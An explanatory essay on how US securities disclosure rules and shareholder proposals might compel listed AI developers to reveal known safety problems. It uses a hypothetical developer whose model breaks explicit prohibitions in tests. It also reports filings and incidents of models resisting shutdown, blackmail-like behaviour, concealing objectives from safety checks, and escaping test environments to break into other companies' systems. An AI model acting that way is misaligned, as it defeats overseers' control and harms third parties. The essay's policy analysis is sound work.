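# Securities disclosure law and shareholder proposals as ways to make AI developers reveal safety problems

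## Public companies, the SEC and which AI developers are listed

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors, and in the United States it relies mainly on disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business, finances and risks, keep that description up to date, and avoid misleading the people who rely on it. Shareholders also vote at the company's annual meeting, and SEC Rule 14a-8 lets even a fairly small shareholder put a request for a report on the ballot. These tools were not designed for artificial intelligence, but they matter to AI safety because most of the companies that build the most capable models now have public shareholders, and because those companies learn things about their models, in testing and in use, that outsiders cannot see.

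### The regulator and the companies it covers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency in charge of this system. Congress created it in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. The president appoints its five commissioners, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Securities and Exchange Commission*. The SEC makes companies publish information and pursues those that break the rules. The SEC's *What We Do* describes the aim as "timely, accurate, and complete information" for people deciding where to invest. SEC staff also review filings to check that they comply with the law.

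The SEC does not judge whether a product is safe. A company can sell a dangerous product, describe the danger accurately to its investors, and still comply with securities law, even if it is breaking other laws.

In everyday speech a public company is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. The SEC generally uses the term for a company with a legal duty to report. The SEC's *Public Companies*, a guide for individual investors, lists three ways a company can take on that duty, which are selling securities in a public offering, such as an initial public offering (IPO), reaching a certain number of investors, or registering voluntarily. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must register if it lists shares on a US exchange, or once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders on its books or 500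 who are not "accredited" investors (roughly, people with enough wealth, income or expertise to do without the SEC's protection). The company need not count people who received their shares as part of their pay, so a start-up can give stock to thousands of employees and remain private.

### Four documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a registration statement, which for most US companies is Form S-1. The prospectus is the part of that statement written for buyers. Securities Lawyer 101's *Public Company SEC Reporting Requirements* explains that the company has a continuing duty to report once the registration statement takes effect.

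The annual report, Form 10-K, then covers much of the same information every year. It contains audited accounts, a discussion of the year's results and a section called "risk factors", where the company lists what makes its shares risky to buy. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the financial information and some of the other contents, which gives them a personal reason to ask what their staff have left out. The company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters.

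Public companies must report some events before their next periodic report by filing a current report, Form 8-K, often within four business days of the event. The SEC's examples include a major contract, an acquisition, a change of auditor and the departure of a director. None of the SEC's examples is a discovery about a product, such as an engineer's finding that a model had deceived its testers.

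The proxy statement goes to shareholders before they vote. It describes the matters to be decided, such as the election of directors and executive pay, and includes shareholder proposals. A proxy is the authority to cast someone else's vote, and most shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending the meeting.

All these filings go into EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. They are written for investors, but journalists, researchers, rival companies and other regulators can read them too, which is a large part of their appeal to people who care about AI safety but own no shares.

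### Whom the system protects

Congress wrote the 1934 law after a crash that it blamed partly on secrecy. "There cannot be honest markets without honest publicity," a House committee wrote. The law was meant to serve people who buy and sell shares, and that is still its purpose. Members of the public who never invest may benefit from what companies publish, but the disclosure requirements are not based on what those people need to know.

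Suppose a developer's testers find that its voice model will help run telephone scams on elderly people, and that the filter meant to stop this catches only some attempts. The people who lose their savings are neither shareholders nor customers. Their losses affect the company's accounts only if somebody sues and wins, a regulator imposes a fine, or paying customers leave in response. If the company estimates a one in ten chance of a $500 million bill, the expected cost is $50 million, or about 0.003% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. An investor could reasonably disregard a cost that small, even though the harm to the victims is serious.

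The gap is wider for the largest harms, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a model helped someone cause a disaster that cost society several times what its developer was worth, investors would not bear the damage beyond the company's value.

Investors and the public overlap, since anyone with a pension plan or a mutual fund probably owns shares in public companies, as the SEC points out. But companies write filings for the pensioner as a part-owner, and being the target of a scam gives the same pensioner no special claim on them. Disclosure law therefore addresses the public's worries about AI only where they also become investors' worries. Both kinds of worry were present when the AI developer Anthropic began trading in November 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company...* (2026) mentioned investors' fears of an AI bubble and,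 separately, public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods.

### What counts as material

No filing can contain everything a company knows, so the law sorts facts by whether they are "material". The definition of that word comes from a lawsuit over a 1969 takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. It then offered its own securities in exchange for TSC's remaining shares, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement in favour of the deal. Northway, one of those shareholders, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were.

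In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as too low an appeals court's test that treated as material any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Court instead required "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. This means that a reasonable investor would see the missing fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". The test does not require proof that the fact would have changed a vote. The Court was concerned that, under a lower standard, managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

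The Court's treatment of Northway's complaints shows how the total mix works. The proxy statement had not mentioned that National's chief executive also chaired TSC's board, but it had prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five directors. The Court would not rule that one more sign of influence was so obviously important that no trial was needed. The complaint about price was harder to decide. The proxy statement cited a bank's opinion that shareholders would get a "substantial premium" over the market price. The same bank had valued warrants included in the package at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25. By the appeals court's calculation, using the lower figure cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The Supreme Court disputed parts of that reasoning and left the question for a trial, because whoever hears the evidence normally decides what a reasonable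 shareholder would infer.

The total mix seems to include what an AI developer has published outside its SEC filings. Many developers publish a system card with each major model, which reports the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. If a system card has already described a flaw clearly, repeating it in the annual report may add little. A flaw that has not been made public is much more likely to alter the total mix.

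The second case concerned an event that might never happen. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about a merger since 1976, and it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure. In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument, adopted the TSC definition for Rule 10b-5, and added a test for uncertain events that weighs how probable the event is against how large it would be "in light of the totality of the company activity".

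Rough multiplication illustrates the idea, though the Court did not turn it into a formula. A 2% chance of losing half the company's value counts about as much as a certain loss of 1% of it, so an unlikely event can be material if it is serious enough. The Court's own example was a small company being bought out in a merger. Because the merger would end the company's independence, talks can become material early, even though most such talks fail.

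This arithmetic is hard to apply to AI. The Court pointed to board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as evidence of how probable a merger is. Nobody has comparable evidence on how often a model that misbehaves in a test goes on to cause a disaster. The nearest equivalent might be how seriously the company took the finding, such as whether it reached the board or delayed a launch, but a court might not accept that analogy.

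In *Basic*, the Court rejected an argument for the agreement-in-principle rule, that early merger talks are so tentative that news of them would only mislead people. It quoted an appeals court's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". A developer would presumably get a similar answer if it argued that a preliminary test result was too uncertain for shareholders to handle. But the Court also refused to hold that denying a fact makes it material, so a company can make an untrue statement about safety without breaching Rule 10b-5 if what it hides would not matter to a reasonable investor. Materiality alone also does not create a duty to speak.

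### What a developer might know

Here, a *known safety problem* means a dangerous behaviour, failure or weakness that a developer has itself found in a model or its safeguards. Some forms fit the materiality test better than others.

The most familiar form is a failed evaluation. Before release, developers test whether a model will, for instance, give working help with a biological weapon or hide what it is doing from its human supervisors. A bad result is evidence of what could happen, but it was obtained under artificial conditions, so there is much room to dispute how likely the harm is. There is less room after an incident, such as an AI agent working for a customer breaking into a computer system without permission. The event has already happened, and the dispute shifts to how large the consequences are and whether it will happen again.

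A weak safeguard is different again, because the model may be behaving as expected. If a company relies on a filter to block dangerous requests, and its own staff can get past the filter in an afternoon, the danger depends on who else works out how. Finally, there are internal warnings, such as when a safety researcher writes to management that the launch schedule leaves no time for proper testing. The researcher may be mistaken, and large companies produce many such memos, but the memo does establish that somebody raised the matter, and when. That can become important if the company later tells investors that all is well.

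None of the leading materiality cases is about an AI model. The nearest precedent involves Matrixx, a drug manufacturer that argued that reports of harm from its product could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Supreme Court rejected that threshold in 2011 and returned to the "total mix" of information, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*. An AI developer therefore could not dismiss a few alarming incidents as immaterial just because it had no statistics on how common they are.

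The word "known" excludes outside criticism that investors can read for themselves. For example, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The word also excludes dangers that no one at the company has noticed. One drawback is that a developer that tests less will know less and have less to disclose.

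### Which developers are listed

Until 2026, anyone who wanted to use securities law on AI developers had to work through large technology groups for which AI models were one business among several. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had recently merged with his AI developer, xAI, when it raised $75 billion in its IPO (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Its shares began trading on 12 June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Older accounts that call Anthropic a private company, including many analyses of what disclosure law can reach, are out of date on this point.

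| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Regular SEC reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google, Google DeepMind) | Listed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Listed | Yes |
| Meta | Listed | Yes |
| Amazon | Listed | Yes |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Listed since 12 June 2026 | Yes, since its IPO |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Yes, since its IPO |
| OpenAI | Private | No |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the large exception because it is a private company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public in 2026, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Rule 10b-5 still applies when a private company sells its shares, but outsiders cannot look up its annual report.

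The other six are listed, but their positions differ. Under *Basic*, the size of an event depends on the totality of the company's activity. Amazon also sells groceries and rents out computers, and SpaceX launches rockets, so a serious flaw in one AI model could matter little to either company's shareholders. Constantin describes Anthropic as the first big "pure-play" AI stock, meaning its investors are betting on AI and very little else. The same flaw in an Anthropic model would affect nearly everything the company sells.

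## When a known AI safety problem must be disclosed

US securities law has no general rule that a company must disclose every material fact, meaning everything a reasonable investor would want to know. A company can lawfully withhold such a fact unless a specific rule requires disclosure. Most of those rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, and they differ in what triggers them and how quickly a company must act.

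Larkfield, a Nasdaq-listed AI developer with a market value of $2 trillion, files its annual report in February. In mid-March its testers give the flagship model 1,000 simulated office jobs, each with an explicit prohibition, such as one against deleting the backups or one against moving money without approval. The model violates the prohibition in four of the jobs. Retraining reduces this to one, and nobody at Larkfield knows how to get it to zero. The testers designed the jobs to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but they cannot say how much lower. The model is already on sale, and no customer has complained.

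### Risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss, in its prospectus and every annual report, the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The SEC last amended the item in *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020). According to the National Law Review, the SEC wanted companies to focus on risks that reasonable investors would consider important. A guide from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that any material change in these factors between annual reports goes in the next quarterly report. Larkfield's next quarterly report is due in early May, about eight weeks after the tests.

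Larkfield sells a model that customers are supposed to be able to leave alone with their work, so a tendency to ignore prohibitions is probably a material risk. But Item 105 requires a description of the risk, and it is much less clear that it requires the evidence. Larkfield could write that its models may take actions that users have not authorised, add that this could cost it customers, and leave out the 1,000 jobs, the four failures and the incomplete fix. Investors would learn that the danger exists, much as it does at every other developer. (Whether "may" is itself misleading once the thing has happened is a separate question, and investors have sued over it.)

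Item 105 discourages generic risks, but companies still list many. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, supported adding risk factors to annual reports when he was a commissioner in 2005. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), he recalled expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now, on average, one of the longest in the annual report, and Atkins called it disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers". Lawyers have reason to list many risks because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue when the danger materialises. Larkfield's sentence about unauthorised actions could easily end up many pages into the section, among generic risks such as earthquakes and exchange rates.

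### Known trends and uncertainties

Item 303 governs the part of the annual and quarterly reports where managers explain the company's results. They must disclose "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are "reasonably likely to have", a material effect on sales or income. Larkfield's deadline is therefore the same early May report.

Larkfield certainly knows about the uncertainty, but its link to revenue is harder to establish. Item 303 would probably apply if large customers were delaying renewals until they saw better test results, or if the only reliable fix made the model slower and more expensive to run. If sales were growing as before and no customer had asked about the problem, managers could reasonably conclude that Item 303 did not apply.

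Item 303 also treats rare disasters differently from *Basic*, under which an enormous loss can make up for a low probability. Under SEC guidance from 1989, this balancing does not apply to Item 303, because Item 303 has its own standard, "reasonably likely." Managers first ask whether the event is likely to happen. If they can determine that it is not, they need not disclose it, however bad it would be. If they cannot, they must assume that it will happen and disclose it unless a material effect on the company is not reasonably likely. On paper, at least, Larkfield therefore cannot leave out an event merely because it has no idea how likely the event is.

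### Cybersecurity incidents

The SEC's closest equivalent to an incident-reporting system is a pair of cybersecurity rules it adopted in 2023. One of them, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to describe in its annual report any processes it has for "managing material risks from cybersecurity threats", say whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to, and explain how its board oversees them.

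Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company that "experiences a cybersecurity incident" and judges it material to report what happened and the likely impact within four business days. The four days start when the company judges the incident material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must make that judgment "without unreasonable delay". The US attorney general can postpone the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

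Larkfield's tests do not trigger Item 1.05. The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. Larkfield's staff ran the tests deliberately, in simulated offices, and put no real systems or information in danger.

The answer would be different if the model had escaped the simulation and deleted files on Larkfield's own servers. Larkfield would then have to file if the damage was material, because the definition does not require a human attacker and the SEC said when it adopted the rules that an accident can count. If the model, still running on Larkfield's servers, had instead broken into a hospital's network and corrupted patient records, the event would be worse but would fit the rule less well, because the definition covers harm to the reporting company's systems and data.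 If the hospital belonged to a listed chain, the chain might have to file an 8-K about Larkfield's model while Larkfield did not.

Regulation S-K has no equivalent of these rules for the behaviour of AI models. No item requires a developer to describe how it tests its models, and no item of Form 8-K requires it to report a bad test result within four days, although a company may use the form to announce anything it considers important. Some states have separate incident-reporting laws for AI developers.

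### Facts needed to complete a statement

Rule 12b-20 instead depends on what the company has already chosen or had to write. Besides the information required in a report, the company must add "such further material information, if any, as may be necessary" to keep its required statements from misleading (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). eCFR's *§ 230.408 Additional information* sets out a nearly identical rule for registration statements. Neither rule has its own deadline, and both apply each time the company files.

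Suppose Larkfield's annual report says, "Our agents work within the limits that customers set." The company had no reason to doubt that sentence in February, but by May it knows of four jobs in which the agents exceeded those limits. If it repeats the sentence in its May report, Rule 12b-20 probably requires it to add that fact or rewrite the sentence. If the May report does not discuss how well the model follows instructions, the rule may not require the company to disclose the four jobs.

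This rule is the most likely to lead to disclosure of the actual finding rather than a warning about the general kind of danger. But Larkfield's lawyers can easily avoid the problem by deleting the sentence.

### Silence after *Macquarie*

The Supreme Court considered this kind of silence in a case about fuel oil. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ship fuel, effective by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

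An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the cap's likely effect. A trial court dismissed the complaint, but an appeals court revived it, holding that a breach of Item 303 could support the claim by itself.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that "[p]ure omissions are not actionable under Rule 10b–5(b)," even where another rule required the company to speak. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements and the omission of facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. The Court concluded that an investor must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading. It noted that Congress had expressly created liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and that Rule 10b-5(b) contains no such language.

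Moab, supported by the federal government, had argued that investors know what Item 303 requires and so take silence to mean there is nothing to report. That seems a fair description of how people read filings. The Court answered that accepting this argument would in effect delete the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general disclosure requirement. It added that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself.

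For Larkfield, the decision changes who can bring a case more than what the company must publish. If Item 303 covers the test results and Larkfield says nothing on the subject, it has broken an SEC rule, but shareholders who lose money cannot sue it under Rule 10b-5(b). If Larkfield says its agents respect customers' limits but withholds the results, those shareholders may have a claim.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for Pure Omissions* lists questions that the Court did not answer, including what counts as a statement made and when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. These questions matter for AI developers because they often discuss safety in system cards and interviews as well as in filings, so few could claim to have been silent. Still, the decision rewards companies for saying less, even on subjects like safety where outsiders want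 more disclosure.

Two other constraints slightly limit a company's freedom to stay silent. Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange listing rules require companies to release material news promptly, but the exchanges enforce these rules, and investors generally cannot sue over a breach. A company that trades in its own shares, for example by buying them back, must also disclose any material secret first or hold off trading.

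### The sums for a $2 trillion company

Most of these rules depend on materiality, which for an uncertain event means weighing its probability against its magnitude. No court has fixed a percentage at which a loss becomes material. Accountants often start from 5% of a figure in the accounts, but SEC staff have warned them not to rely on that alone. A more generous yardstick, for illustration, is 1% of the company's market value, which for Larkfield is $20 billion.

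The figures below are invented, like the company. They show four things that might follow from a model that sometimes ignores prohibitions.

| Outcome | Chance | Total harm | Part borne by shareholders | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw becomes known and customers cancel contracts | 30% | $200 billion | $200 billion | $60 billion | 3% |
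| The model causes a serious accident and Larkfield pays part of the damages | 5% | $40 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.025% |
| A catastrophe bankrupts Larkfield | 0.1% | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $2 billion | 0.1% |
| The same catastrophe, but Larkfield survives | 0.1% | $20 trillion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.005% |

Only the lost contracts pass the 1% threshold. The catastrophe that bankrupts the company is by far the worst outcome in the table, but its expected cost is a tenth of that threshold. A total loss of the company would need a probability of one in 100 to reach $20 billion in expected cost, and one in 20 to reach the 5% threshold.

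The shortfall arises because most of the loss would fall on people other than shareholders. A one in 1,000 chance of $20 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $20 billion, which would be exactly at the 1% mark if Larkfield's shareholders had to bear all of it. But they cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their part is $2 billion and the other $18 billion falls on everybody else. If Larkfield survives because the courts hold it responsible for only $100 billion, the shareholders' part drops to $100 million, about what a company of this size might lose in a routine lawsuit, and the public is no safer. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage would bring shareholders' expected loss closer to the total, and might make a safety problem material that is not material now.

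Materiality also depends on a company's size, so a more valuable company can treat a greater danger to other people as immaterial. A smaller developer, worth $20 billion, that faced the accident in the second row would have an expected loss of 2.5% of its value and would have a hard time calling that immaterial.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide. A reasonable investor might give a small chance of losing everything more weight than the calculation does, particularly when the company's own tests are the source of the worry, and a court could agree. The probabilities are also guesses. If someone at Larkfield put the chance of the bankrupting catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would be $40 billion, which would reverse the conclusion.

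A diversified investor, such as a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, would lose money on nearly all of them in a $20 trillion disaster, so its financial interest is much closer to the public's than the table implies. It is doubtful that the law takes that interest into account. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), Atkins said that reasonable investors share an interest in "the financial returns of the investment", and that information must at least help them evaluate those returns to be material. He rejected "double materiality", the idea that companies should also report their effects on society. The Supreme Court's definition of materiality does not mention financial returns, and Atkins supports that step by citing speeches by two other SEC commissioners, so a court might disagree. But his view guides the agency that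 writes and enforces the rules.

### Proposals for AI-specific rules

A rule that explicitly named AI would be one way round the difficulty. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the agency, recommended something similar on 4 December 2025. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted the SEC to make companies define "artificial intelligence", disclose any board oversight of its deployment, and report how they are deploying it and how this affects internal operations and consumers. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025) quotes a discussion draft in which "if material" qualifies only the effects, whereas in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)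 it qualifies the whole reporting item. The committee suggested adding these requirements to existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Items 106 and 303, and giving companies up to a year to prepare. It criticized "uneven and inconsistent" disclosure and cited a finding that only 40% of S&P 500 companies provide AI-related disclosures and only 15% disclose anything about board oversight.

None of this would do much to reveal Larkfield's test results. The committee was thinking mainly of companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring's examples include an airline explaining how AI affects its prices and a financial firm reporting what it spends on automated investment advice. A developer could define AI, name the board committee that oversees it and describe its products without mentioning that a model had disobeyed its testers. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related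 Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) makes the related criticism that the committee asked about the effects of deployment but not expressly about its risks.

Even this modest proposal met resistance. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Atkins urged the SEC not to write "prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing' that affects a business". He argued that existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects on their results, risks and business models. Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that a question about board oversight would push companies to set up oversight bodies they did not need. Commissioner Mark Uyeda doubted that companies could separate AI's effects from the rest of their operations, according to the law blog Free Writings & Perspectives. The blog's own objection was that hardly any company would admit to having no board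 oversight, so investors would get generic language. In March 2026, Atkins told a meeting of financial regulators that "disclosure checklists" are no substitute for disclosure based on materiality, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

The history of risk factors supports the worry about generic language. In 2020 the SEC began to require a summary from any company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages. According to Atkins, many companies kept the long version and put a summary on top. But Item 105 is the kind of broad, materiality-based rule he prefers, and companies have still filled it with boilerplate. The committee did not propose anything as specific as requiring developers to publish how often a model breaks explicit prohibitions in a specified test. Such a narrow requirement would be harder to answer with boilerplate, but tests of this kind go out of date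 quickly, and developers could train their models to pass them.

### The 2026 reforms

Meanwhile, Atkins has set out to shorten Regulation S-K as a whole. In his January *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked for public comments by 13 April on how to focus the rules on material information.

In his February speech he floated two ideas for risk factors. One was a common list of risks that apply to most companies, which each company could refer to instead of writing its own version. The other was a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability, for companies that do not mention the impact of publicised events likely to affect most businesses. Larkfield's test results are neither public nor common to most businesses, so the safe harbor should not cover them. The common list might remove generic text and leave room for risks specific to Larkfield, or it might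 include a line about AI systems malfunctioning that Larkfield could cite without saying more.

In July, Atkins spoke favourably of a "materiality overlay", which several law firms had suggested. It would let a company omit any information required by Regulation S-K that is not material. This would change little for Items 105 and 303, which already depend on materiality. It would matter more for requirements that apply whether or not the information is material, such as Item 106's requirement to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risks. Atkins argued that long filings bury what investors need, and expected "market forces" to bring out anything else they want. But market forces are unlikely to bring out a test result that investors do not know exists.

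The SEC's agenda called for a proposal on Regulation S-K in the autumn, as Ho (2026) reported in *SEC's Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*. The proposal it published on 13 November, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), was narrower. It deals mainly with executive pay and would not amend Items 105, 106 or 303. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and that the existing requirements stay in force in the meantime. Those requirements therefore still applied to Larkfield's finding in early December 2026.

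The other change under discussion would let companies file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. The SEC proposed it in May, as Atkins announced in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026). *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify investment professionals, warned that the change would widen information gaps. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, reports more than 200,000 public comments and 99% opposition, though organised campaigns tend to attract people who already agree with them. The SEC had announced no final rule by early December.

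If the SEC adopts the proposal and Larkfield takes up the option, the model's mid-March failures would not have to appear in a periodic report until about August, instead of early May. Customers would have been using the model for nearly five months by then.

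## What AI developers' filings say about safety problems

Like the imaginary Larkfield, real developers can either warn investors that a model might misbehave or tell them that a particular model did. Their filings about AI mostly contain warnings. The main exception is Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, in which the company told investors that four of its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. But Anthropic had already published this on its website in far more detail.

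### Warnings that fit any developer

Microsoft and Alphabet began warning investors about AI about four years before ChatGPT came out. In its annual report for the year to June 2018, Microsoft wrote that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that the data behind them could be insufficient or biased. Alphabet wrote in its report for 2018 that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges, which might hurt its brands. In its report for 2023, Meta listed harmful content, inaccuracy, misinformation and bias among the risks of generative AI.

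These statements were accurate, but they would have been at almost any company working on AI. None of them named a model, a test or an incident. A reader of Microsoft's sentence could not tell whether its engineers had just found a serious flaw or its lawyers were describing software in general. Developers' system cards are a better source on how a particular model did in testing. Google, for example, publishes results of its tests for dangerous abilities in the cards for its Gemini models.

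In *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, the blogger Carpenter (2026) quotes a sentence from Anthropic's prospectus that begins "AI algorithms may be flawed", the same five words Microsoft had used eight years earlier. The sentence goes on to mention bugs, misleading outputs and "ethical considerations". By 2026 Anthropic knew much more about what was wrong with its models than this sentence discloses.

Such warnings have also become much more common. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing in response. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it,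 so the figures are weak evidence about developers. They do suggest that warnings can become more common while giving very little information.

### SpaceX on Grok

When SpaceX went public in June 2026, it had to describe the risks of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. It told investors that features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode "present heightened risks" because their output is harsher and more irreverent than that of its standard products. These risks included explicit content, misinformation, "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and more attention from regulators.

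This is more useful than Microsoft's sentence, because an investor can connect the danger to a product decision and ask why the company made it. But anyone who had tried the two modes could have guessed most of it. The word "potential" is also odd, because around the start of 2026 users had already made sexualised images of real people with Grok, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

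SpaceX and Anthropic are hard to compare directly, since AI is only part of SpaceX's business. But SpaceX's passage on Grok concerns a feature that it chose to sell and that customers could see, while Anthropic's most striking disclosures concern events in its own testing.

### How Anthropic worded the danger

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in them, compared with 15,600 in the 2012 IPO filing of Facebook, now Meta. The section seems to have grown during drafting, since an early version that Reuters saw in September had 80 pages on risks, according to *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (TechSpot, 2026).

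However, the length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its candour about safety. Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its risk factors, though few people fear losing control of a quantum computer. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary commercial matters, such as a dispute with the Pentagon and contracts that oblige it to pay for computing power it may not need.

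The most quoted passage is about existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Anthropic worded it carefully, reporting that people have concerns without stating whether the company shares them. It describes the danger as arising only "if" developers and users lack appropriate safeguards, and gives no probability.

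Some of those people had been much blunter. In the weeks before the filing, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), replied that the researcher was right. According to The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the decade, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

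If investors took those estimates at face value, the risk would clearly be material. A 10% chance of losing everything would lower a company's expected value by 10%, or $150 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, before discounting for the time until the loss. Leaving the subject out would have been very hard to defend. But Item 105, the rule on risk factors, does not clearly require a company to disclose its chief executive's estimate of the odds.

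Before Anthropic's filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor saying there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The mock version is more direct in one respect, because it refers to the company's own products, while Anthropic's actual sentence on existential risk refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems", whoever builds them.

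Elsewhere Anthropic was more direct about itself, writing that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It called its safeguards "incomplete" and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Mills, it also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. These passages describe things that have already happened, which is rare in a section where companies usually write "may" and "could".

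Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If a company's tests get worse at finding problems, its filings could become more reassuring while its models become more dangerous, without anyone at the company lying.

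### What Anthropic had already published

The break-ins are the best case for comparing a filing with what a developer already knew, because Anthropic published so much about them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

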